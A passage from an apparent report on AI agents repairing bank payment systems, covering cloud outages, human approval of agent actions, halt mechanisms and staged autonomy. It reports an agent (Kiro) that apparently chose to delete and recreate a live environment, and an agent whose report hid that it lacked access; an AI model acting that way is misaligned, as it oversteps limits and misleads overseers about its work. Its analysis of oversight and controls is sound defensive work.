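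Both actions were permitted, and each made sense given the information the program had, but the slow Enactor's information had gone out of date between the check and the action. The same problem could occur at a bank with two repair agents. One agent might move the payment service to a standby database while the other, working from a diagnosis ten minutes old, shuts down that database because it appears idle. A gate that approved each action when the agent first proposed it would let both through. To prevent this, the gate would have to check each action again at the moment of the change, taking into account what the other agent was doing.

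Restoring the addresses did not end the outage, and some of AWS's automatic repairs then made it worse. The system that manages physical servers had lost track of many of them and tried to register them all again. There were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines.

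Later that morning, the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to fail for new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. The checking system removed healthy equipment from service, returned it when the next check passed, and removed it again. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic failover. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way.

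Redshift is an AWS database for analysing data. When the login credentials on a Redshift server expire, automation replaces the server. On 20 October AWS could not start new servers, so the replacements got stuck halfway and the databases stopped answering queries. Engineers restored the last of them the following morning, more than a day after the outage began. Ordinary AWS servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Deleting a bank's servers and ordering new ones is a harmless repair on most days, but an agent that responded to slow payments this way during the outage could have destroyed working servers that the bank could not replace.

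The outage began at 07:48 British time on a Monday. By 09:31 the monitoring site Downdetector had received 6,925 complaints about Lloyds, according to The Independent, though that figure doesn't show how many customers could not use their accounts. Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of the same group, restored their services after several hours, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* lists the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed and the British tax authority's website among the other services that failed.

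### The agent and the deleted environment

Nobody attributes that outage to an AI agent. The closest published case to an agent's no-touch repair going wrong is a much smaller AWS outage two months later, though Amazon disputes that description. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that a service showing customers their AWS costs had been interrupted for 13 hours. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of at least two recent outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called them small but entirely foreseeable.

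Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. Before publication, it had told the Financial Times that a second incident had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the second incident happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

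Only the anonymous sources say that the agent itself chose deletion. Amazon does not deny that the tool was involved, though it called this a coincidence, and it accepts that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that in both incidents the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

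Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment. The agent's choice still mattered, because the permissions allowed other actions too. Deleting and recreating an environment is a sensible way to fix a broken test system that nobody depends on, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to do it to a live service. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check.

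Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. "Gen-AI assisted changes" also covers code that people wrote with AI help, so the phrase is not evidence about repairs that an agent made alone.

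### The US outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States raised the separate question of what happens when people change systems faster than they can test them. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed for hours on Thursday the 12th. On Friday the government halted all flights. On Monday the 16th, thousands of customers had trouble with online banking, and on Tuesday news broke that the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, had gone down.

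The official explanations had little in common. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems, and said that it was isolated and not a cyberattack, according to *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026). Microsoft blamed a problem during an upgrade and said there was no indication that attackers or AI agents had caused it. Officials traced the halt in flights to a faulty router that overwhelmed the ageing air traffic control system. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". By Monday evening Chase was again processing transactions normally, according to *Bank outage* (Weaver, 2026).

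Within days, the Washington Sun gave a different account, citing three unnamed sources. It reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix security flaws that AI had found (quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026). A congressional official said that organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once", more than the systems were designed for. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked badly installed patches to the NSA and banking outages (Forlini, *A failure of implementation*, 2026).

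On 24 November Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said that real-time patching in response to AI was behind the recent banking glitches and that customers' money was safe, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that in October the bank had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models had found.

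In *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), the fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the central claim misleading and two broader claims unproven, because explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator contradicted the central claim. It published this verdict six days before Moynihan's explanation appeared. The banks' and the NSA's explanations also only weakly contradict the claim, because a rushed patch can introduce a software bug and installing patches is a form of maintenance. Both explanations could be true but incomplete. The faulty router does not obviously fit the patching account.

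It is also unclear how many banks had a fault of their own. Forlini wrote that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all suffered outages that week. Chase said other banks slowed down only in transactions with Chase. The company that runs Zelle, a payment service many US banks share, said its network was fully operational. If Chase was right about all of Monday's trouble, Moynihan was explaining either another bank's fault or separate glitches at his own bank.

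The government added to the confusion by giving conflicting explanations. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said new technology was overwhelming very old computer systems and that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he instead blamed "the SI", meaning superintelligence, in an interview with Fox News. No evidence has appeared for that claim. Administration officials said the outages were unconnected.

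None of these accounts describes an AI agent that installed a patch on its own. In the patching account, AI models found the flaws, and people decided what to install and when. The outages therefore don't show how often an agent's unapproved repairs go wrong. If the patching account is right, they suggest that human approval does not always prevent failures, because staff had presumably approved the patches that failed. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A reviewer who sees only the recommendation stops few harmful changes.

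The outages also illustrate a risk that would apply to agents: making more changes raises the chance of an outage, even if no single change is riskier. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, against about 170 a year earlier. Suppose a bank had to make a separate change for each flaw, and each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage in the month would be about 16% with 170 changes and about 75% with 1,400. If rushed testing also doubled the risk of each change, the chance with 1,400 changes would rise to 94%. Real updates bundle many fixes together, so these figures are only an illustration, but the risk would probably still rise with the number of fixes.

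Delaying updates also carries risk. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He also expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall. Slashdot also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who expects more capable models to keep finding new flaws.

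An agent that repairs faults can also make changes faster than it can test them, even though it does not usually face an attacker. With the faulty payment release, an agent needed about ten minutes of data to judge a repair. An agent that makes a change every minute will have made nine more before it can judge the first. If payments then fail, neither the agent nor an engineer can easily tell which of the ten changes to undo.

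### One mistake at many banks

JPMorgan Chase's failure reached customers of other banks because those banks exchanged payments with it. Failures can also spread between banks that don't deal with each other but depend on the same supplier. Retail Banker International reported estimates that AWS has up to 30% of the world's cloud market, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%. Repair agents add another shared dependence, because many banks may buy the same product, and different products may run on the same language model.

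Sharing an agent can make banks more likely to fail together without changing the average number of failures. Suppose ten banks meet the same rare fault on the same day, and each bank's agent has a 1% chance of responding with a harmful repair. If the agents err independently, the chance that two or more banks fail together is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten fail is practically zero. If all ten banks use the same agent and it makes the same choice everywhere, the chance that all ten fail is 1%. The expected number of failed banks is 0.1 in both cases, so a bank that applies the break-even rule only to its own repairs would see no difference.

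Someone whose bank is down can often pay with a card from another bank, or borrow from a friend who uses one, but this stops working when most banks are down. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the Bank of England considers that an outage at a single firm does not necessarily threaten financial stability, but that a failure at several organisations at once, or at one systemically important firm, could. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main vulnerabilities in its 2024 report on AI. It also warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms behave alike. That warning was about trading, lending and pricing, but the same reasoning applies to repairs.

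A repair that is correct for each bank can still do harm when many banks' agents make it at once. Suppose a cloud region fails and 60 banks' agents all recommend a failover to the same standby region, which has room for 20. Moving would be right for any one bank, but together they overload the region and slow down the banks already running there. Human engineers also tend to choose the obvious standby, but they do so over an hour or two, so the later ones can see that it is filling up. Agents that all respond to the same alarm within a minute act before they can see this.

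Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that British MPs on the Treasury Committee wrote to the government during the AWS outage to ask why it had not yet designated AWS as a critical third party. Regulators began overseeing AWS in that role almost nine months later. The designation covers cloud services, but an undesignated supplier of repair agents could affect just as many banks, for instance by sending all its customers a faulty update on the same night.

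Sharing a supplier also has advantages. The supplier sees far more incidents than any single bank, and it can correct a mistake found at one bank before the others meet the same fault. Whether this outweighs the risk depends on whether mistakes show up at one bank first or everywhere at once. Banks that buy from different suppliers could still receive the same wrong diagnosis. Claude Code and STRATUS have separate designs, yet both missed the failing disk in *SREGym*.

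## What human oversight can mean when the machine acts first

A bank that lets an agent repair its payment systems will usually promise human oversight, which can mean four different things. Someone can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it, decide in advance what it may do, or review its repairs afterwards. If each action needs approval, the agent can't act first, but the other three kinds of oversight allow it to.

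| Form of oversight | What the person must know | Time available | Errors the person can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The state of the system now, and what the action will affect | Minutes, while the outage continues | A wrong target, or a repair that doesn't fit the fault |
| Watching, with power to stop | The same, and what the agent is doing at this moment | Only as long as the action takes | Slow or repeated mistakes |
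| Fixing limits in advance | How much harm each type of repair can do | Weeks | Dangerous types of action, but not a permitted action at the wrong moment |
| Reviewing afterwards | What happened, from records the agent cannot alter | Days | False success and badly drawn limits, too late for the incident itself |

### Approving every action

An approver can refuse a bad repair only if they know something that the agent's proposal omits or gets wrong. For example, if the agent proposes restarting the payment servers, the approver needs to know that a release went out at 14:00 and that memory is climbing only on the servers running it. At 03:00, the approver has the agent's own summary and a few minutes to read it, while customers cannot pay.

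Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review an agent's commands. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers use its coding agent, which asked permission before each command. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check that classifies commands as safe or risky blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

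The break-even examples set h, the share of harmful repairs that a reviewer stops, at 50% or 90%. If h is 13.6%, with a ten-minute wait and 200 minutes of extra outage per harmful repair, waiting for approval is worthwhile only if more than 37% of the agent's repairs are harmful. No bank should use an agent that harmful, with or without approval. The testers also refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

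Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were also doing a task set for a study and had no system of their own to protect. An engineer responsible for a bank's payments would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

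Usage data from the coding agent suggest that asking people to approve plans instead of single commands could improve approval. Users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with, but people also have more reason to read one plan than the fifteenth command in a row. A bank could therefore ask its engineer to approve "return the payment service to version 41, one server at a time" and let the agent issue the individual commands.

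Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct its errors if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Someone asked to approve a repair by phone faces the same imbalance, because tapping yes takes less effort than getting up to investigate.

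Experts are less prone to the bias, but they still show it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they switched from a correct judgement to the system's wrong one. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

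*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of the studies it reviewed reported automation bias and four found none. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The other four studies all tested experts on tasks from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that, on easy identification tasks, participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than members of the public, after adjustment for age, sex and trust in AI.

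A bank can therefore hope for an h well above 13.6% if the approver knows the system and is responsible for it. It can also measure h by occasionally showing approvers a bad proposal that the software would never carry out. These tests should be rare, because artificially raising a system's failure rate makes operators stop trusting it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest watching for very short review times and requiring approvers to open the evidence before they can approve a proposal.

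### Watching with the power to stop

The warning about artificial failures comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on chemical plants and flight decks that people still cite in debates about AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate and makes those tasks harder.

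Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can monitor a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to call the person, who then needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

An agent may finish its repair long before that. If an action takes T minutes and a person needs r minutes to notice it, understand it and press stop, the person can prevent at most a fraction 1 − r/T of the action, and none of it if r is longer than T. The table compares an engineer at a desk, who needs five minutes, with one at home, who needs 25.

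| Action | Time to finish | Share prevented after 5 minutes | Share prevented after 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart 20 payment servers at once | 10 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Switch to the standby database | 1 minute | 0% | 0% |
| Replay 60,000 payments at 100 a second | 10 minutes | 50% | 0% |
| Roll back 20 servers, one every 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 95% | 75% |

Even the 50% figure for the replay is too high. In the earlier example, the 3,000 payments that had already reached other banks were the oldest in the queue. If the agent replays the queue in order, all 3,000 duplicates leave in the first 30 seconds. An engineer who presses stop after five minutes prevents no duplicates and holds back 30,000 payments that should have gone out.

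Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how long people can take to stop a fault, and few banks could expect to respond faster. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to policy data triggered faulty code, and the data spread worldwide within seconds. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, engineers were working on the incident within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The "red button" to switch off the faulty part was ready after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out after about 40.

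Bainbridge concluded that if a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. A bank can instead slow the agent down. A stop button is useful for the rollback in the table only because the agent waits five minutes between servers, but that wait also prolongs the outage for customers.

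### Deciding in advance and reviewing afterwards

People who set limits in advance have weeks to think and can consult the payments team, the database team and the people who deal with other banks. They can rule out whole types of action, such as deleting a database. But they cannot foresee every situation in which a permitted action becomes harmful. For example, a routine server replacement becomes harmful on a day when the cloud provider cannot supply new servers. An error in the limits also affects every incident until someone corrects it.

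Later review can find such errors, as long as the reviewer has evidence from outside the agent. A reviewer who reads only the agent's incident list will see three successful restarts but not the release that caused them. Making someone sign the list achieves little. Bainbridge pointed out that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The damage a mistake does depends on how many repairs the agent can make before people review them. If the agent makes 40 restarts a week and the team reviews them on Fridays, it can repeat the same mistake 40 times before the team checks. Software that withdraws the agent's permission after five unreviewed restarts would reduce that to five.

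### Engineers who seldom handle incidents

All four jobs require people who understand the system, but an agent that repairs most faults leaves them little practice. If ten engineers share 200 incidents a year, each handles 20. If the agent takes over 90% of those incidents, each engineer handles two, and they will be the ones the agent could not repair.

Bainbridge expected operators to struggle when they take over from automation, because people retrieve knowledge less well when they seldom use it and learn to control a system only by acting and seeing the result. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need more skill than average, because they take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

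Bainbridge based her argument on industrial plants and gave few measurements. Nobody seems to have measured how fast engineers lose the ability to diagnose faults once an agent does it for them. There is some evidence that an agent can help inexperienced engineers. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, interviewed six on-call engineers at a company about a diagnostic agent that could only read data. They estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on faults in an unfamiliar messaging system, but two to five minutes on routine ones. An engineer three months into the job said that its explanation was enough to find the next step. But reading an explanation is not the same as practice, and Bainbridge doubted that people remember much of what they learn without practical exercises.

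Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A bank could have engineers diagnose some incidents before they see the agent's answer, and rehearse severe outages on a copy of the payment service. The rehearsals should include faults that no runbook covers, because Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. A company may have to spend more on training as its automation improves.

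### Knight Capital and the human baseline

The case for human approval depends on people repairing systems more safely than agents, but staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, made a fault worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC investigated Knight's losses, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

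In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, and no one else checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

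Staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one repair attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run the old function too, and the losses grew faster.

This was a rollback, the standard repair after a bad release, and an agent that saw strange trading after a new release might have chosen it too. The probe that solved the payment case would have helped here. Suspicion fell on the release at the bank because the two servers on the old version were healthy. At Knight, the server on the old version was the faulty one, so comparing the eight servers would have given evidence against a rollback.

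Human monitoring did not stop the trading either. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits for those positions and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, which the trades would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading, and the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

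This disaster shows that a bank should compare the agent's error rate with that of its own engineers, which few banks have measured. A single case is not enough to establish how often people make outages worse. The case also supports some kinds of human checking. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server. That check would have taken place days before the incident, without the time pressure of an outage.

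### What people notice that agents miss

Defenders of human approval reply that engineers know things that aren't in any log. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to set up software in a new region. The team had enlarged its servers the previous Tuesday without updating the documentation. If the engineer was at the meeting about the change, they tell the agent and the task succeeds. Otherwise, the agent relies on the outdated documentation and fails, possibly without anyone noticing.

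Many developers want to keep control because they think agents lack the context to make good decisions. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6% of respondents wanted AI to help them understand an incident, for example by listing the affected services and recent changes, but did not want it to change production systems without oversight. One respondent doubted that an agent would have enough "background/historical context to make the correct decision". *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* compares current agents to an engineer hired for a single incident, because they discard what they learned once it is over.

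These are opinions and illustrations, but *ARGUS* also reports some observations. The agent named the correct cause of all ten faults that the researchers introduced. Two raters then scored its reports, and a practising on-call engineer reviewed the scores and lowered several that both raters had agreed on. In one case, the raters had passed a repair that could not work, because the agent suggested looking for a missing program in Amazon's store of packaged software when the program came from a different store.

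In a real incident, the same agent correctly reported that a program could not start because its package was missing. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the package, but the agent could not see this because it had no access to that part of the cloud account, and its report did not show that it lacked this access. All six engineers trusted the agent's diagnoses more than its proposed repairs.

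Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, studied 189 software incidents in which automation played a part and found that people had to step in to resolve 75% of them. Companies rarely write a report about a fault that a script repaired unnoticed, so the collection contains mostly cases in which automation was not enough, and the 75% should not be read as the rate at which automation fails in general.

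Security teams have had a similar experience with language models. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) describes the work of two engineers, one at an auto lender and one at a food company. With read-only access, their assistant cut the average time to respond to threats by 22%. When teams asked it to act on alerts, it created new incidents, so they adopted the rule "no gate, no action".

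A bank could give its agent much of this missing context by opening more systems to read-only access, recording changes promptly and keeping a calendar of paydays and planned maintenance. The human advantage also depends on who answers the call, because an engineer from another team probably lacks some of this context too. Approval therefore adds most when the approver works on the affected system and the repair depends on facts that the bank has not written down.

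### Controls that work at the agent's speed

Zhao and colleagues require at least an action envelope, small-scale trials, outcome checks and a kill switch for an agent that repairs systems on its own. People design these controls in advance, and software separate from the agent applies them in seconds.

An action envelope has to be specific enough for a program to enforce. Instead of "may restart servers", an entry might allow the agent to restart one payment server at a time, at most twice an hour, if at least 18 of the 20 servers are healthy, no other change is under way and the next settlement deadline is more than 30 minutes away. The agent would also have to save a copy of the server's memory before restarting it. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many such narrow envelopes, each for a reversible action, rather than through general command-line access.

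Limits on rate and reach have to cover the whole system, not each agent separately. Suppose the payment service needs 16 of its 20 servers to carry the afternoon's traffic. If two have already failed, the agents together can take at most two more out of service. Two agents that are each allowed to restart two servers could leave the service with only 14.

A trial, which engineers call a canary, applies the repair to a small share of traffic first. If the service handles 100 payments a second, one server in 20 handles five a second, or 3,000 in ten minutes. Suppose 0.2% of payments normally fail, and a bad repair raises this to 2%. The trial server will then show about 60 failures instead of six, which is easy to detect, and the bank will have avoided about 1,026 extra failures on the other servers. At night, with one payment a second across the whole service, the same server handles only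 30 payments in ten minutes, so the expected number of failures is less than one whether the repair is good or bad. The envelope should therefore set the length of the trial by number of payments rather than by time.

A trial also has to test the part that might fail. Google had released its faulty code region by region, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release. Some repairs do not allow a trial. For example, a bank with one core ledger cannot switch a twentieth of it to the standby site.

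With automatic rollback, the controlling software saves the old settings before the repair and restores them if a measurement passes a limit that people set beforehand, such as 1% of payments failing. The agent does not control this step. The software should reverse a change only once and then call an engineer, because the outage will last longer if the agent keeps reapplying the change and the software keeps removing it. As Knight's staff found, restoring the earlier state is safe only if that state still works, so the bank has to test it too.

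A separate program with its own access to the data, rather than the agent, should check that the system has recovered. *SecRespond* (2026), which tested language models on cleaning up after break-ins, found that the models rarely recommended checking that the fix had worked or that normal services still ran. The separate program could send small test payments between accounts that the bank owns, and compare the bank's list of sent payments with the payment network's list. For the faulty payment release, it should also check again after two hours, since a restart would hide the fault for about 70 minutes.

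A halt mechanism should withdraw the agent's permission to change anything, rather than rely on the agent to obey an instruction to stop. The agent should keep read access, because engineers will want its help with diagnosis. The bank also has to decide, for each type of repair, what happens if the agent is halted partway through. Stopping between two servers in a rollback is harmless, but stopping in the middle of a failover could leave both databases accepting changes. Any on-call engineer should be able to use the halt without asking a manager.

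Software can also trigger a halt. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking for approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A bank could similarly make its repair agent ask for approval after two failed repairs.

Only a drill can show whether the halt works. The bank should run the agent on a copy of the payment service, order a halt at an unannounced moment, and measure the time from the order to the agent's last change. If the agent can make one change a minute and the halt takes four minutes, the bank has to plan for four more changes after the order. Drills also let engineers practice taking over, which they don't get to do when the agent succeeds.

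### From shadow running to write authority

A bank can grant write authority in stages. Zhao and colleagues propose stages that begin with old incidents and end with a few repairs that the agent makes alone. They advise choosing a first repair that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. The stages in the table follow their proposal. The numbers are illustrative and use the same statistics as the break-even rule.

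| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Diagnose the bank's past incidents from stored records | It does at least as well as the engineers did, and admits when the evidence is insufficient |
| Shadow running | Investigate live incidents and record the repair it would make | Engineers judge 60 proposals of one type and find none harmful |
| Supervised repair | Make the repair after a person approves it | 300 proposals of that type, none harmful, and a tested way to undo each |
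| Alone on one service | Make that repair during working hours | Faults do not return within a day, and recovery is faster than with approval |
| Alone at any hour | Make that repair at night as well | The same results, month after month |

If none of 60 proposals is harmful, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful proposals is below about 5%. With 300 proposals and none harmful, the limit falls to about 1%. In shadow running, nobody carries out the proposals, so the count of harmful ones depends on engineers' judgement of what would have happened.

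Supervised repair tests real outcomes, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs, the approver refuses eight that would have done harm, and the other 92 go well. The log of completed repairs contains no failures, even though the agent would have done harm eight times if it had acted alone. The bank therefore has to count the refusals. It should also have someone review them later, since approvers sometimes refuse good repairs.

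A repair that the agent proposes five times a week takes more than a year to reach 300. A rare repair, such as a failover of the core ledger, will never reach that number, so the agent can gain write authority this way only for common repairs.

The engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed wanted a similar path. They would begin with commands from an approved list, then allow changes that can only restrict access, and still require a person's approval before execution. None proposed full autonomy. *Diviner*, a diagnostic agent for large systems, leaves all repair decisions to people.

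Zhao and colleagues say an agent should return to shadow running until it qualifies again if engineers override it more often, more of its repairs need undoing, the monitoring data changes, or the supplier changes the model. Taken strictly, this could keep an agent from ever acting alone, because suppliers release new models every few months and collecting 300 proposals takes longer than that. A bank can insist that the supplier keep the old model available, or accept weaker evidence, such as a replay of stored incidents and a few weeks of supervised repairs. Weaker evidence is easier to defend for restarting one server than for any repair that moves money.

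### A policy for one payment service

The following policy is for a payment service with 20 servers, a core ledger with a standby copy, and an agent that has completed the stages above for its most common repairs. It broadly follows the ranking of repairs by how hard they are to undo.

| Repair | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one payment server | Agent alone | 18 healthy servers, two restarts an hour, memory saved first |
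| Add up to four servers | Agent alone | The ledger has spare connections |
| Lengthen the wait between retries | Agent alone | Within a tested range, and the old setting returns after an hour |
| Roll back a release | One approver, or the agent alone if the team tested the reversal before the release | No change of data format, and a trial on one server first |
| Turn away some payments | One approver | A limit on the share, and a time at which the block ends |
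| Switch the ledger to the standby copy | Two approvers, one from the database team | Proof that the old site has stopped accepting changes |
| Replay a payment queue | Two approvers, one from payment operations | A comparison with the network's record of payments received |
| Edit ledger data, delete anything or change access rights | People only | The agent may prepare a proposal |

The rollback row matters most because so many incidents follow a change. If the team that wrote version 42 has tested that version 41 can read version 42's data, a person has in effect approved the reversal in advance, with time to think. The agent can then roll back the faulty release at 3:00 without waking anyone. If the team hasn't run that test, the agent has to call an engineer.

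In the daytime version of the incident, the alarm sounds at 15:10. The agent may immediately lengthen the retry wait and restart one server, so that some customers can pay while it investigates. By 15:20 it has found that memory climbs only on the new version. If nobody has tested the rollback, the agent sends one engineer a plan that begins with the memory comparison between versions. The engineer approves it at 15:25, and the agent rolls one server back to version 41. Ten minutes later, that server's memory is level and its payments are succeeding, so the agent rolls back the rest in groups. The separate check keeps the incident open until the ledger has cleared its queue.

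If no approver answers within ten minutes, the software calls a second person and then a manager. It never treats silence as consent, because that would let it make every repair in the table without human approval on nights when nobody answers. Outages will sometimes last longer as a result. A bank that cannot accept longer outages should pay for a second engineer on call.

Two approvers are better than one only if they check different things. If each independently stopped half of the harmful repairs, together they would stop three-quarters. But two people who read the same summary from the agent tend to make the same mistake, as the two raters in *ARGUS* did. Under the policy, before a queue replay, an engineer therefore checks whether the connection has recovered, and someone in payment operations checks which payments the network has already received. Neither should see the other's answer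 before giving their own.

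## When a fault the machine has repaired must be reported

A bank must tell its regulators about serious incidents, in some countries within an hour, even if an agent makes the repair. The rules rely on someone at the bank knowing what has happened. If an agent repairs a payment service at night and closes the incident ticket, the bank may have a reportable incident that none of its staff know about.

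### Triggers and deadlines in four jurisdictions

Bank outages concern two British regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. Their joint reporting rules take effect on 18 March 2027. The rules and guidance are in the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) and *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), and the PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026). Until then, firms tell their supervisors about material incidents under older rules, which the FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* summarises. Payment firms already have a four-hour deadline for reporting major incidents.

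In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* defines a "major" incident, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* sets the reporting deadlines. In the United States, the three federal banking regulators adopted a 36-hour notification rule in 2021. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, sets its deadlines in a notice on technology risk management, reissued in 2024.

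| | What triggers a report | First report due | What follows | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The firm reasonably believes an incident poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, or a risk to the soundness of firms, to markets or to financial stability | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of determining that a threshold is met. For payment providers, 4 hours from first detecting a major incident | Updates after significant changes, and a final report within 30 working days of resolution, or 60 at most | From 18 March 2027 |
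| EU | The incident affects a critical service and passes at least two of six thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | A second report within 72 hours, and a final one within a month of the latest update | In force |
| US | Actual harm to a system or its data has materially disrupted services to a material share of customers, a major business line or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | No set form and no further report | In effect since 2022 |
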